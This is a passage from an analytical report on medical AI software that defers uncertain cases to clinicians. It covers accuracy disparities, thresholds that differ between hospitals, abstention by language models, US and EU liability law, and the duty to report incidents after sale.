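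Coleman's third option is to use the answer with less confidence. This relies on clinicians to discount advice appropriately, which the experiments in the previous section suggest they often fail to do, and it is unavailable when the device works alone. Coleman also argues that the tool would not need FDA approval because it only assesses whether a device is suitable. That looks doubtful, since the legal definition of a device includes components and accessories, and a hospital might rely on this check to decide which patients a clinician sees.

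### Better on average, worse for some patients

A program can also defer in a way that improves its average accuracy while making it less accurate for one group. Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this in several image and text datasets, including one of chest X-rays in which the model had to detect fluid around the lungs. Patients with fluid were more likely to have a support device, such as a tube, visible on the X-ray, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube.

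Suppose there are 900 patients for whom the shortcut works and 100 for whom it fails. These figures are invented:

| | Right if the program answers everyone | Right among those it answers after deferring |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut works | 810 of 900 (90%) | 690 of 700 (99%) |
| Shortcut fails | 40 of 100 (40%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| All patients | 850 of 1,000 (85%) | 705 of 750 (94%) |

Average accuracy rises by nine points, but accuracy for the smaller group falls by ten. Deferral removes low-confidence answers, whether right or wrong, and leaves the high-confidence ones, which are mostly right in the larger group and mostly wrong in the smaller group. Jones and colleagues showed that, under fairly general assumptions about how confidence is distributed, deferral raises a group's accuracy if the model had been right on more than half of that group, and lowers it if the model had been right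 on less than half.

Few makers would sell a program that is wrong on most patients in a large group, but they may not notice the same problem in a small group, particularly if their data do not record what its members have in common. Deferral can also widen the accuracy gap between groups even when it improves accuracy for every group. Jones and colleagues found that deferral helped groups more evenly when the model was about equally accurate for all of them beforehand, so the remedy may be to change how the model is trained rather than to adjust the deferral threshold.

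### Thresholds that do not transfer between hospitals

A cutoff that works at one hospital can fail at another because more of the second hospital's patients have the disease. For example, a program might use the same cutoff at two clinics, and at both clear 60% of healthy patients and miss 5% of cancers. In a screening clinic where 5 in 1,000 women have cancer, about one in 2,400 of the women it clears would have the disease. In a clinic for women with symptoms, where 100 in 1,000 have cancer, the figure would be about one in 109.

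The scores can also shift. A different scanner might make every image look slightly more suspicious, causing the program to defer many more cases, or slightly less suspicious, causing it to clear cancers it would have deferred elsewhere. A software update can have a similar effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on the same Norwegian data. The older version, which both MASAI and the Córdoba trial used, gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. That is an improvement, but a score of 9 no longer means quite what it did in the trials. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

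Differences between patients at the same clinic can also affect results. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that one AI system recalled 7.1% of women at their first screening, while the first human reader recalled 11.8%. At repeat screenings, the AI had the highest recall rate. A clinic with many new patients would therefore get different results from one with mostly returning patients.

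Hospitals also choose different thresholds. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, recall fell by about 20% in a Danish programme after AI was introduced and rose by about 13% in a Spanish one. The review attributes such differences to where each programme set the threshold and how it settled disagreements, not to the algorithm. It treats the workload saving as a setting the operator chooses. An authorisation that covers the software but not the threshold would leave much of the product's safety up to the hospital.

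### Whether language models know when not to answer

Programs that read mammograms produce a score, and the maker sets a cutoff, whereas a language model usually has to state in words that it cannot answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. On MediQ, a set of medical cases with details missing, the models almost never abstained. Training models to reason step by step made them more accurate but reduced abstention by 24% on average. Some models expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Telling the models when to abstain helped somewhat.

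The models in that test, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) also tested mostly old models, on medical exam questions with essential details removed. Human reviewers thought abstaining was right for 78% of a sample of the altered questions, but the models abstained on only 13% of that 78%.

Newer models do better, but how much better depends on the test. *CLEAR* (2026) removed the correct answer from published clinical cases. GPT-5.2 abstained more than half the time when it could reject all the options, but only 25% of the time when it had to answer that it did not know. The lower rate is more relevant to deferral, which is closer to answering "I don't know" than to rejecting the options.

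*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on open-ended conversations with the second half of the user's last message deleted. A good reply would notice that information was missing, ask for it or express suitable uncertainty. In a sample of 50 replies, AI judges considered 76% appropriate on average, but a panel of three physicians accepted only 54%. Afrasyab was on the panel, and the two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%. Some of the shortened messages were still answerable. Among the 28 replies to clinical questions that lacked relevant information, the difference was larger, with the AI judges accepting 79% and the panel 50%. If a maker uses AI judges to grade its product's deferrals, the product could therefore look considerably safer than it would if clinicians graded them.

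Making a model more cautious may reduce the share of cases it answers without making it much better at identifying the cases it would get wrong. In a psychiatric test, *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) found that models that abstained more often when they lacked information generally also abstained more often when they had enough. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, often committed to a diagnosis too early.

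The choice of model also greatly affects what the software does. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* gave three recent models the same 200 sets of evidence, built from 50 synthetic cases, and at least two of the three chose different actions in 137 of them. Even with all the evidence available, they differed in 37 of the 50 cases. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of those 50, while Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more information in half of them, although no more was available. A company that replaced the model in its product could change which patients reach a clinician, even if its instructions to the model stayed the same.

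Unsafe questions need separate tests, because a patient who asks how to take a dangerous dose may have supplied all the necessary information. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) uses 1,100 high-risk queries to measure whether a model refuses adequately and whether it offers a safe alternative. A refusal alone could pass the first measure but leave the patient without help.

Makers can train a model to abstain or calculate its confidence, rather than rely on the doubts it expresses unprompted. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model to abstain, and that model flagged missing medical details where other models assumed them and chose a diagnosis. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) calculated confidence from how closely the prescriptions produced by successive versions of a prompt agreed. Raising the confidence threshold gave more precise recommendations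 for fewer patients, as it should. This measure is closer to the score that a mammography program produces, and a maker can test it in the same way.

### The numbers a regulator would need

How often a program abstains reveals little about whether it abstains on the right cases, as *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) points out. A regulator would need at least three numbers, and the Córdoba trial shows that a maker can obtain them:

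| Number | Why it matters | Córdoba trial |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Shows how many cases the program decides alone | 63.6% |
| Selective risk | Shows how often those decisions are wrong | At least 11 missed cancers in 19,917 examinations |
| Accuracy on deferred cases | Shows how well clinicians handle the cases they receive | Radiologists found 228 of 241 known cancers (95%) |

The maker should also record what the program would have answered on the deferred cases. If it would have been right on nearly all of them, it is deferring the wrong ones. A maker can measure selective risk by having clinicians read the cases the program kept (as in Córdoba), following the patients (as in MASAI), or preferably both.

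Each number should be broken down by patient group, equipment and hospital. IDx-DR's trial had only 819 results, which leaves few patients in any one group. Even if a program missed no cancers in a group, the maker would need about 3,000 cleared examinations from that group to rule out a true rate above one missed cancer per 1,000 cleared examinations. The Córdoba trial, with 19,917 cleared examinations, could support that claim for six groups at most, and only if the program missed no cancers in them.

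Many makers will not have that much data for every group before sale. They can collect some of the missing data by monitoring the program in use, but for a program that works alone, a regulator could limit the intended use to the groups with enough evidence. The program would then pass everyone else to a clinician under a fixed rule, regardless of its confidence in a result.

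## Who is liable when software defers, or should have

Device law sets out what a maker must do before selling medical software. Civil liability law determines who pays when a patient comes to harm, and the answer depends on what the software and the clinician each did. Four events cover most of the possibilities:

1. The software defers and the clinician makes a mistake.
2. The software gives a wrong answer and the clinician follows it.
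3. The software gives a right answer and the clinician overrides it.
4. The software defers so often, or so late, that it delays the patient's care.

Courts have decided few such cases. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and analysed 51 decisions on physical injuries from software, some of them outside medicine. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds no clear framework yet for claims against AI developers. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Much of the analysis below therefore applies general rules to a kind of software that courts have barely considered.

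### What a patient has to prove in the United States

A patient who sues a clinician for negligence has to show that the clinician owed a duty of care and breached the standard of care, and that the breach caused the injury. The standard is what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done in the same circumstances, although many states still look mainly to professional custom. Each side calls expert witnesses, and the jury decides which to believe. A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own. In one case that Mello and Guha describe, a patient sued a hospital for failing to update the software on a surgical microscope.

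The patient can sue the maker for negligence or under product liability law, which covers defects in manufacture, design and warnings. For a design defect, most states require proof that a reasonable and safer alternative design existed.

Courts have hesitated to treat software as a product. MedTech Intelligence describes an appeals court ruling on a program that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial. The court held that the program was not a product, because it was intangible and nobody distributed it commercially. But in *Lowe v. Cerner*, a suit over software for entering medical orders, a court upheld a claim that a defective interface had misled physicians into thinking they had placed an order.

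Evans and Pasquale argue in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software* that FDA regulation should lead courts to treat the software as a product rather than a service. Congress gave the FDA power over products, not services, so a state court that called a regulated device a service would in effect be ruling that the FDA had exceeded its powers.

The learned intermediary doctrine also protects makers of prescription drugs and devices. A maker generally satisfies its duty to warn by warning the clinician, who is then responsible for informing the patient. The doctrine suits software that advises a doctor, but it fits poorly when software decides a case alone, because no clinician is there to inform the patient.

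The other rule is federal preemption, under which federal law overrides conflicting state law. Since 1976, federal law has barred states from imposing device requirements that differ from the federal ones or add to them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court applied this to a heart catheter with premarket approval. The FDA had reviewed the safety of that design, so the patient could not use state law to argue for a different one. He could sue only for breaches of state duties that matched federal requirements. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had let a patient sue over a pacemaker part with 510(k) clearance, because the FDA had checked mainly that it was equivalent to an older device.

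Most AI devices are in class II, so *Riegel* protects few of them. Its protection is less certain for devices authorised through De Novo, such as IDx-DR, because the FDA writes special controls for each new type and a maker could argue that these count as federal requirements. Evans and Pasquale think the FDA's approach to software still allows most product liability suits, except perhaps some involving class III devices.

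### The gap around Non-Device CDS

The maker of Non-Device CDS has no FDA approval or clearance, so it cannot claim preemption under *Riegel*. It also cannot show the jury that the FDA reviewed its design. In most states, such a review would count as evidence in the maker's favour even without preemption.

The maker of exempt software may still be safer from liability than the maker of a reviewed device. Evans and Pasquale explain that it can argue its software is a service, so product liability does not apply. It can also argue that a physician who relied mainly on the software used it improperly. The law exempted the software because the clinician would judge independently, which also makes the clinician the natural defendant.

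Evans and Pasquale suggest a way for patients to hold the software's manufacturer liable. The patient's lawyer would ask the physician on the witness stand how the software arrived at its recommendation. If the physician cannot explain, the software lacks the transparency its manufacturer intended, and the patient can argue that this is a manufacturing defect. The argument is clever, but a court might well resist it because a manufacturing defect usually means that one item came out differently from the rest, and every copy of a program is the same.

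Software covered by the FDA's policy on single recommendations is legally a device, and so probably a product, but no regulator has reviewed it.

### What changes in the European Union on 9 December 2026

Patients in the EU sue clinicians and hospitals under national law, which generally requires proof of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove when AI was involved, through disclosure of evidence and a presumption of causation. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so each country's ordinary rules still apply.

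The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) will soon make claims against makers easier. It expressly defines products to include software, and it covers products that makers place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved that date by one day. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive that does not mention software.

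Liability under the new Directive is strict, so a careful maker can still be liable. The patient has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several provisions help with the proof:

- **Disclosure.** Once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary. The court can protect trade secrets. For software that defers, the evidence could include test results at different confidence thresholds.
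- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the maker withholds that evidence, if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- **Technical complexity.** If the patient faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its effect, and shows that it is likely, the court must presume it.

The maker can rebut each presumption. It also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was on sale or under the maker's control. It generally cannot use the defense that the defect arose after sale if the cause was its own software update or its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

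Article 13 matters most for software that works alongside a clinician, because a third party's act or omission does not reduce what the maker owes the patient. Only fault by the patient, or by someone for whom the patient is responsible, can reduce the award. Suppose a patient suffers €1 million of damage, and a court attributes 30% of it to defective software and 70% to a careless doctor. The maker could have to pay the full €1 million, then try to recover the doctor's share under national law. In a US state where each defendant pays only its own share, the maker would owe the equivalent of €300,000.

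National laws transposing the Product Liability Directive are running late. In August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished transposing it (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a patient in a country that transposes the Directive late may have to rely on the old national law or sue the state for the delay.

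The rules will also vary somewhat between member states. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not allow the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge, while Germany keeps it in most cases. Finland and Sweden propose softer wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to obtain.

### The software defers and the clinician errs

In the US, the clinician is the obvious defendant in an ordinary malpractice claim. The clinician can argue that the software's deferral shows the case was hard, and that other competent doctors would have made the same mistake. But the patient can argue that the deferral was a warning, and that a careful doctor would have ordered another test or consulted a colleague.

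If the maker's records show that the software withheld a correct diagnosis that it had predicted with 70% confidence, jurors may feel that the doctor missed something the software had found. That prediction should not count against the doctor, who never saw it. The patient might instead use it against the maker, by arguing that the software should have shown it.

The maker's best defence is that its software gave no advice and handed the case to a qualified person. That defence weakens if the hand-off was faulty, for example if the screen was blank or the message went to someone off duty. In the nearest precedent, *Lowe v. Cerner*, physicians believed the software had passed on an instruction when it had not.

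A deferral message can mislead clinicians even when they receive it. In the experiment on respiratory failure described earlier, clinicians who were told that the AI had deferred missed more needed treatments than when they worked without the AI. A maker that knew of such results but never tested its own message would struggle to argue that a clinician's omission was unforeseeable.

In the EU, if the software deferred properly, the patient has no claim against the maker because there is no defect, and must instead prove the clinician's fault under national law. If a misleading message contributed to the injury, the patient can sue the maker under the new Directive, and Article 13 prevents the maker from reducing the award by blaming the clinician.

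### The software is wrong and the clinician follows it

The closest decided case is the Supreme Court of Alabama's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023). In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, a young man with a family history of congenital heart defects, visited a clinic that used HeartWise's screening software. The software reported his results as normal, and he died weeks later. According to testimony in the opinion (reproduced on FindLaw), no independent doctor reviewed the data before the report went back to the clinic. The witness said HeartWise did not exercise clinical judgment for the clinic's patients.

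Mello and Guha report that the court let the claim against the physicians go to trial even though the software had reported a normal result. The allegation was that they should have scrutinised that result or reached the right decision themselves. The court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer because the developer was not a health care provider under state law and its licence, which the patient had never signed, left final decisions to the physicians.

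Evans and Pasquale write that developers often use licence terms to shift liability to hospitals and doctors or to require them to cover the developer's losses. These terms cannot waive a patient's own product liability claim, which is one reason it matters whether software is a product.

A patient who brings that claim has to identify a specific design defect. Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs often fail to do this, because pointing to a wrong output is not enough. Software that defers may make it easier, since its threshold is a visible design choice. Suppose the software gave a wrong answer with 82% confidence when the threshold was 80%. The patient could argue that a threshold of 90% was a safer alternative, and that the software would then have deferred. The maker could reply that a higher threshold would have delayed care for many other patients. The jury would have to weigh the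 harm from wrong answers against the harm from delays, much as the maker did when it chose the penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule.

This argument fails if the software gave its wrong answer with 97% confidence, because almost no usable threshold would have caught the error. The patient would need to find another defect, such as a missing check for unfamiliar images. Evans and Pasquale suggest treating the choice of training data as part of the design, so that a maker could be liable for using data that did not represent the patients the software is used on. The patient would still have to show that better data were reasonably available.

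Jurors may be fairly lenient towards a doctor who followed AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults one version each of a cancer case. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or five times that dose, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

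Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new US participants in 2023 and added German physicians and members of the German public. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts whom the court appoints, instead of juries. These are the average ratings, with higher numbers more favourable to the physician:

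| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | About 6.1 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Among US adults surveyed in 2020, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 1.2 points, whichever dose the physician gave. In 2023 it raised the rating by only 0.4 points, so AI advice seemed to protect physicians less. Differences between the survey samples could explain part of the change.

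Both experiments used a single written case without opposing experts, and participants judged only whether the physician had acted reasonably. In many states, jurors also assign percentages of blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) tested how 199 US participants did this in scenarios that were not specific to medicine. About a third initially put some of the blame on the AI system. After learning that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, they often moved that blame to the person who had used it, or to the victim. A jury could similarly shift blame to a clinician if a court had already dismissed the system's maker from the case.

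In the EU, the patient can sue the clinician for fault, the maker for a defect, or both. HeartWise's licence would be no defence to a patient's claim under the new Directive, because Article 15 bars contract terms that limit liability towards the injured person. The maker could still point to instructions telling clinicians to check every result, since a court considers a product's labelling when deciding whether it is defective. But the court also considers reasonably foreseeable use, and the many experiments on automation bias make it hard for a maker to claim that it could not have foreseen clinicians accepting a wrong answer.

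The Directive also requires courts to consider whether a product whose purpose is to prevent damage failed to prevent it. A safety check that should have stopped the software from answering might qualify as such a product. Most diagnostic programs are sometimes wrong even when they work as designed, and it is unclear whether courts will treat each wrong answer as a defect.

### The software is right and the clinician overrides it

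When the software gives the correct answer and the clinician doesn't follow it, the maker is usually not liable, because its software worked. The patient can use the software's answer as evidence in a malpractice claim against the clinician.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 members of the public acting as jurors. In every version of the case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. When AI wasn't mentioned, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. The share fell to 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

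Information about the AI's mistakes helped the radiologist. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed and participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right. For software that defers, though, the error rate on answered cases may be very low. Jurors who heard that a program was right on 98% of the cases it answered might judge a doctor who overruled it more harshly.

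Perceived liability also depends on when the radiologist reads the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment by the same group, with 282 participants, in which the AI had again found the bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan only once, when the AI had already flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI also misses the abnormality. Reading every scan twice would also take up the time that hospitals buy such software to save.

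These results are a problem for the US exemption, which relies on clinicians feeling free to disagree with the software. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, thinks radiologists now have strong incentives not to disagree, and that patients get needless follow-up tests as a result. A doctor who overrides the software can reduce the legal risk by recording why. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends writing down a clinical reason for accepting or rejecting the advice, other than the advice itself. Deferral may also help, because the doctor has no answer to overrule when the software withholds an uncertain prediction.

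The pressure could increase as AI improves. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports an emerging argument that doctors may be negligent if they do not use AI that has become highly accurate or standard in their field.

In the EU, this event falls almost entirely under national law, because the new Directive does not apply without a defect. German physicians may judge more leniently than American jurors. Across all versions of the chemotherapy case, they rated the physician's decision about 0.7 points higher than US adults did. But they too gave their lowest rating to the physician who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose. The German physicians came from four academic hospitals, and court-appointed experts may judge differently.

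### The software defers too often or too late

Suppose a hospital buys a program that should answer 800 of every 1,000 head scans and defer the other 200 to radiologists. The hospital's older scanner produces noisier images, so the program answers only 400 and defers 600. A patient with a brain bleed waits three hours in the radiologists' queue.

In the US, the patient would probably sue the hospital first, for choosing the wrong threshold, providing too few radiologists or ignoring a growing backlog. The radiologist has a good defence if the scan had not yet reached them. The maker could be liable for failing to warn the hospital that coverage might fall with older scanners. A late deferral is easier to attack as a design defect. If the program held an unusable image for 20 minutes when it could have recognised it within seconds, deferring sooner is an obvious safer design.

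Causation will probably be the patient's main difficulty. The patient has to show that earlier treatment would probably have changed the outcome, although some states allow a claim for a lost chance of recovery. The defendants can also argue that the patient would have waited just as long without the software. That argument will often be persuasive if the hospital was short of radiologists before it bought the software, but it fails if the software moved the patient down the queue.

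In the EU, a program that delays urgent care can be defective even if it never gives a wrong answer, because people are entitled to expect that a safety feature will not put them in danger. The presumption that an obvious malfunction is a defect would cover a program that deferred every case to a clinician for a whole night. A gradual fall in the share of cases the program answers would be harder to prove, and the patient would probably need the maker's test data.

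The hospital itself could count as a manufacturer. If it lowered the threshold far below the range the original manufacturer allowed, a court might treat this as a substantial modification, and whoever substantially modifies a product is liable as its manufacturer. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer also includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A hospital that built its own deferring model under the MDR's in-house provision might therefore avoid review by a notified body but still face strict liability. This depends partly on whether courts regard treating patients, particularly in a public hospital, as a commercial activity.

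### Makers that accept liability

In 2019, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that developers of autonomous AI are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and must accept it. The AMA expects developers to carry medical liability insurance and to accept this responsibility in their contracts with users. It would also hold anyone who requires clinicians to use AI liable if that requirement prevents the clinicians from reducing the risk.

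Digital Diagnostics carries malpractice insurance for IDx-DR and takes responsibility for the software's results when clinics use it as instructed. This makes sense for a primary care clinic, whose staff could not have read the retinal photographs themselves. It also gives the company a reason to set the software's limits carefully, since the company bears the cost when the software clears someone it should have referred.

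The commitment covers only the software's result, so it would not cover a specialist's mistake after the software returned "insufficient quality". It also does not guarantee compensation when the software misses a patient's disease, because the patient might still have to prove that something was wrong with the software.

Hospitals can negotiate similar terms for other software. Mello and Guha think hospitals are in a strong position because many AI developers are competing for contracts and patient data. They suggest that developers pay for errors in the model's output and hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. For software that defers, the contract would need to specify who pays when the software fails to defer. Otherwise the developer could call the error misuse by whoever trusted the answer, and the hospital could call it an output error.

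### Whether deferral shifts the blame

Critics can argue that deferral protects the maker at the clinician's expense. In the earlier worked example, clinicians are wrong on 10% of the deferred cases and the program is wrong on 2% of the cases it answers. A jury could easily conclude that the clinicians were five times worse, even though they had the harder cases. Each deferred case also comes with a record that the software had warned the clinician.

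If the hospital also makes clinicians sign off on the cases the program answers, those clinicians may have to defend the program's errors as well as their own. Many physicians already expect this. Physicians interviewed for *It's still 100% on me* (2026) wanted AI tools to make clear that ethical and legal responsibility remained with the user. One, who had testified in a malpractice case, thought a doctor should treat a drug recommendation tool's advice like a colleague's opinion, which does not excuse ignoring professional guidelines.

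The reply is that someone has to decide the difficult cases, and clinicians are better at them. In the worked example, the program would have been wrong on the deferred cases twice as often as clinicians. A clinician can examine the patient, ask questions and order another test. Deferral also frees clinicians from the easier cases, if the hospital lets the program decide those alone and the maker accepts liability for them. On this view, responsibility goes to whoever is best able to prevent the error.

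This reply is convincing if the maker sets the threshold for patients' benefit, but liability gives the maker another motive. An error on an answered case may lead to a lawsuit against the maker, while an error on a deferred case usually leads to one against the clinician. Abstaining therefore carries almost no legal risk for the maker, and under Chow's rule, a penalty near zero means abstaining on nearly everything. Hospitals that pay for high coverage give the maker a reason to answer more cases, but nothing ensures that the two pressures balance at the safest threshold.

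Making clinicians more liable would not necessarily improve how they use AI. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), an economic modeling paper, finds that physicians may use AI too little when their liability is moderate, because they fear being sued. When their liability is high, they may use it too much, because AI firms respond by making their software more accurate.

The criticism that deferral shifts blame to clinicians is fairest when a clinician receives a hard case with too little time, an unhelpful message or no authority to order more tests. Malpractice law can take these conditions into account because it compares the clinician with a careful doctor in the same circumstances. The patient can also sue the hospital that created the conditions. But the clinician may have to go through a lawsuit to establish that the conditions, and not poor care, were at fault. Under Article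 13, an EU patient can recover in full from the maker of software that hands off a case defectively, but the maker can then pursue the clinician. A contract would protect clinicians better than either system does by default if it made the developer responsible for cases the software answers and the hospital responsible for giving clinicians enough time for cases it defers.

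## What must be monitored after sale

Both US and EU law require makers of medical devices to keep collecting information after sale, because a maker tests its software on a limited set of patients and hospitals then use it on many others. These duties date from a time when most devices were hardware, and a broken pump is easy to recognise. A fault is harder to recognise in software that defers, because the maker may have intended it to give no answer.

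### What US law requires

The main US duty is in Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which is binding. A maker has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The official text, in eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me*, also requires the maker to investigate each event and report whatever it could find out by contacting the hospital or testing the device.

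*Medical Device Reporting* (2021), Part 803 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, and it doesn't cover physicians' offices. Many of the primary care clinics that use IDx-DR probably count as physicians' offices, so if IDx-DR gave a negative result to a patient who later lost their sight, the clinic would have no duty under Part 803 to report it.

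The FDA's quality system rule requires makers to evaluate complaints, including those they don't have to report. Since 2 February 2026, the rule has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems. A complaint can be any message alleging that a device is unreliable or performs badly, so a radiologist's email saying "it defers half my scans" would count.

Section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also lets the FDA order studies of some class II and III devices after sale, for example if a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. Federal regulations (eCFR) define failure here as any deviation from a device's performance specifications or intended use, which could include deferring to a clinician far more often than specified. But *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) reports that the FDA considers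 this authority limited and lacks the resources to expand such studies significantly.

No general US rule requires the maker of an AI device to keep measuring its accuracy. *From Bench to Bedside* quotes a 2025 FDA draft guidance that recommends a "postmarket performance monitoring plan", but draft guidance is not binding.

None of these duties applies to Non-Device CDS, because it is not a device. The 21st Century Cures Act requires the Department of Health and Human Services to report every two years on the risks and benefits of the software the Act excluded, but makers do not have to supply data. The duties legally apply to software under enforcement discretion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce them.

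### What EU law requires

The MDR goes further. Articles 83 and 84 require every maker to collect performance and safety data "actively and systematically", rather than only waiting for complaints, and to do so under a written plan for as long as its device is in use.

Makers must also report their findings. Under Article 85, the maker of a class I device updates its report when necessary. Article 86 requires an update at least every two years for class IIa devices and every year for classes IIb and III. The Article 86 updates include sales volume and, where practicable, how often people use the device, so an assessor can compare the number of incidents with the number of cases.

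Under Article 87, a maker normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, but 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and two days for a serious public health threat. Article 88 adds trend reporting for increases in less serious incidents and expected side effects.

The AI Act will add three duties from 2 August 2028, under the omnibus's timetable, unless the proposed reform of device law removes them first:

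- **Article 72** requires makers to monitor how high-risk AI performs in use. Device makers can do this within their existing MDR system.
- **Article 73** requires reports of serious incidents. For medical devices it covers only breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, since the MDR already covers injuries. Software that unlawfully discriminated against one ethnic group might fall under it.
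- **Article 26** requires hospitals to monitor the software, tell the maker about problems, suspend use if they suspect a risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

### When a non-answer is reportable

In the US, what a maker must monitor depends first on what it claimed about the device. FDA's guidance *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) explains that a malfunction is a failure to meet performance specifications, which include every claim in the labelling, or to otherwise perform as intended. In the EU, the term "incident" in the Medical Device Regulation covers malfunctions, declining performance and inadequate information from the maker.

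Suppose a program checks head scans for bleeding. Its labelling promises an answer on at least 80% of scans and, for the rest, a message to a radiologist within one minute. No official example covers such a program, but the rules would probably apply like this:

| What happens | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
| A scan is blurred, and the program defers at once | Not reportable | Not an incident |
| A bug makes the program defer a clear scan, without harm | Malfunction, reportable if a repeat would be likely to cause serious harm | Incident, serious if it might have led to serious harm |
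| The program defers but the message never arrives, and the patient suffers brain damage | Reportable as a serious injury | Serious incident |
| The message arrives on time, but no radiologist is free and the patient suffers brain damage | Reportable if the program may have been a factor | Probably not an incident if the instructions were adequate |
| The program misses a bleed, but a radiologist catches it | Malfunction, reportable if a repeat would be likely to cause serious harm | Serious incident if it might have led to serious harm |

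A delay alone does not make an event reportable in the US. In the FDA's example, a surgical team sets up the wrong size of device and has to fetch another while the patient remains stable. If the device is defective, the same delay may be reportable as a malfunction. The maker of software that defers therefore has to find out whether the software or the radiologists' queue caused the delay.

A warning in the labelling does not exempt the manufacturer from reporting a serious injury. The FDA expects reports even when the harm was anticipated or a failed diagnostic device caused it indirectly. The manufacturer would therefore have to report a deferral that contributed to a death, even if the labelling said "this software may not return a result". Labelling can make a difference when nobody is hurt. If it rules out a particular scanner and a hospital uses that scanner anyway, the resulting failure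 is probably not a malfunction.

A malfunction can still be reportable when a clinician prevents the harm, so every dangerous error a radiologist corrects could in principle reach the FDA. But the hospital has no duty to report these errors, and the radiologist may see correcting the program as part of the job.

Wrong answers are harder to classify than broken parts because makers expect some wrong answers. A program that claims to find 95% of bleeds will miss 5% even when it works as claimed, so a single miss is not clearly a malfunction. The FDA's guidance has no section on this problem. A maker could reasonably treat isolated misses as expected performance and report only those that may have contributed to serious harm, but the FDA would then hear about few of the other misses.

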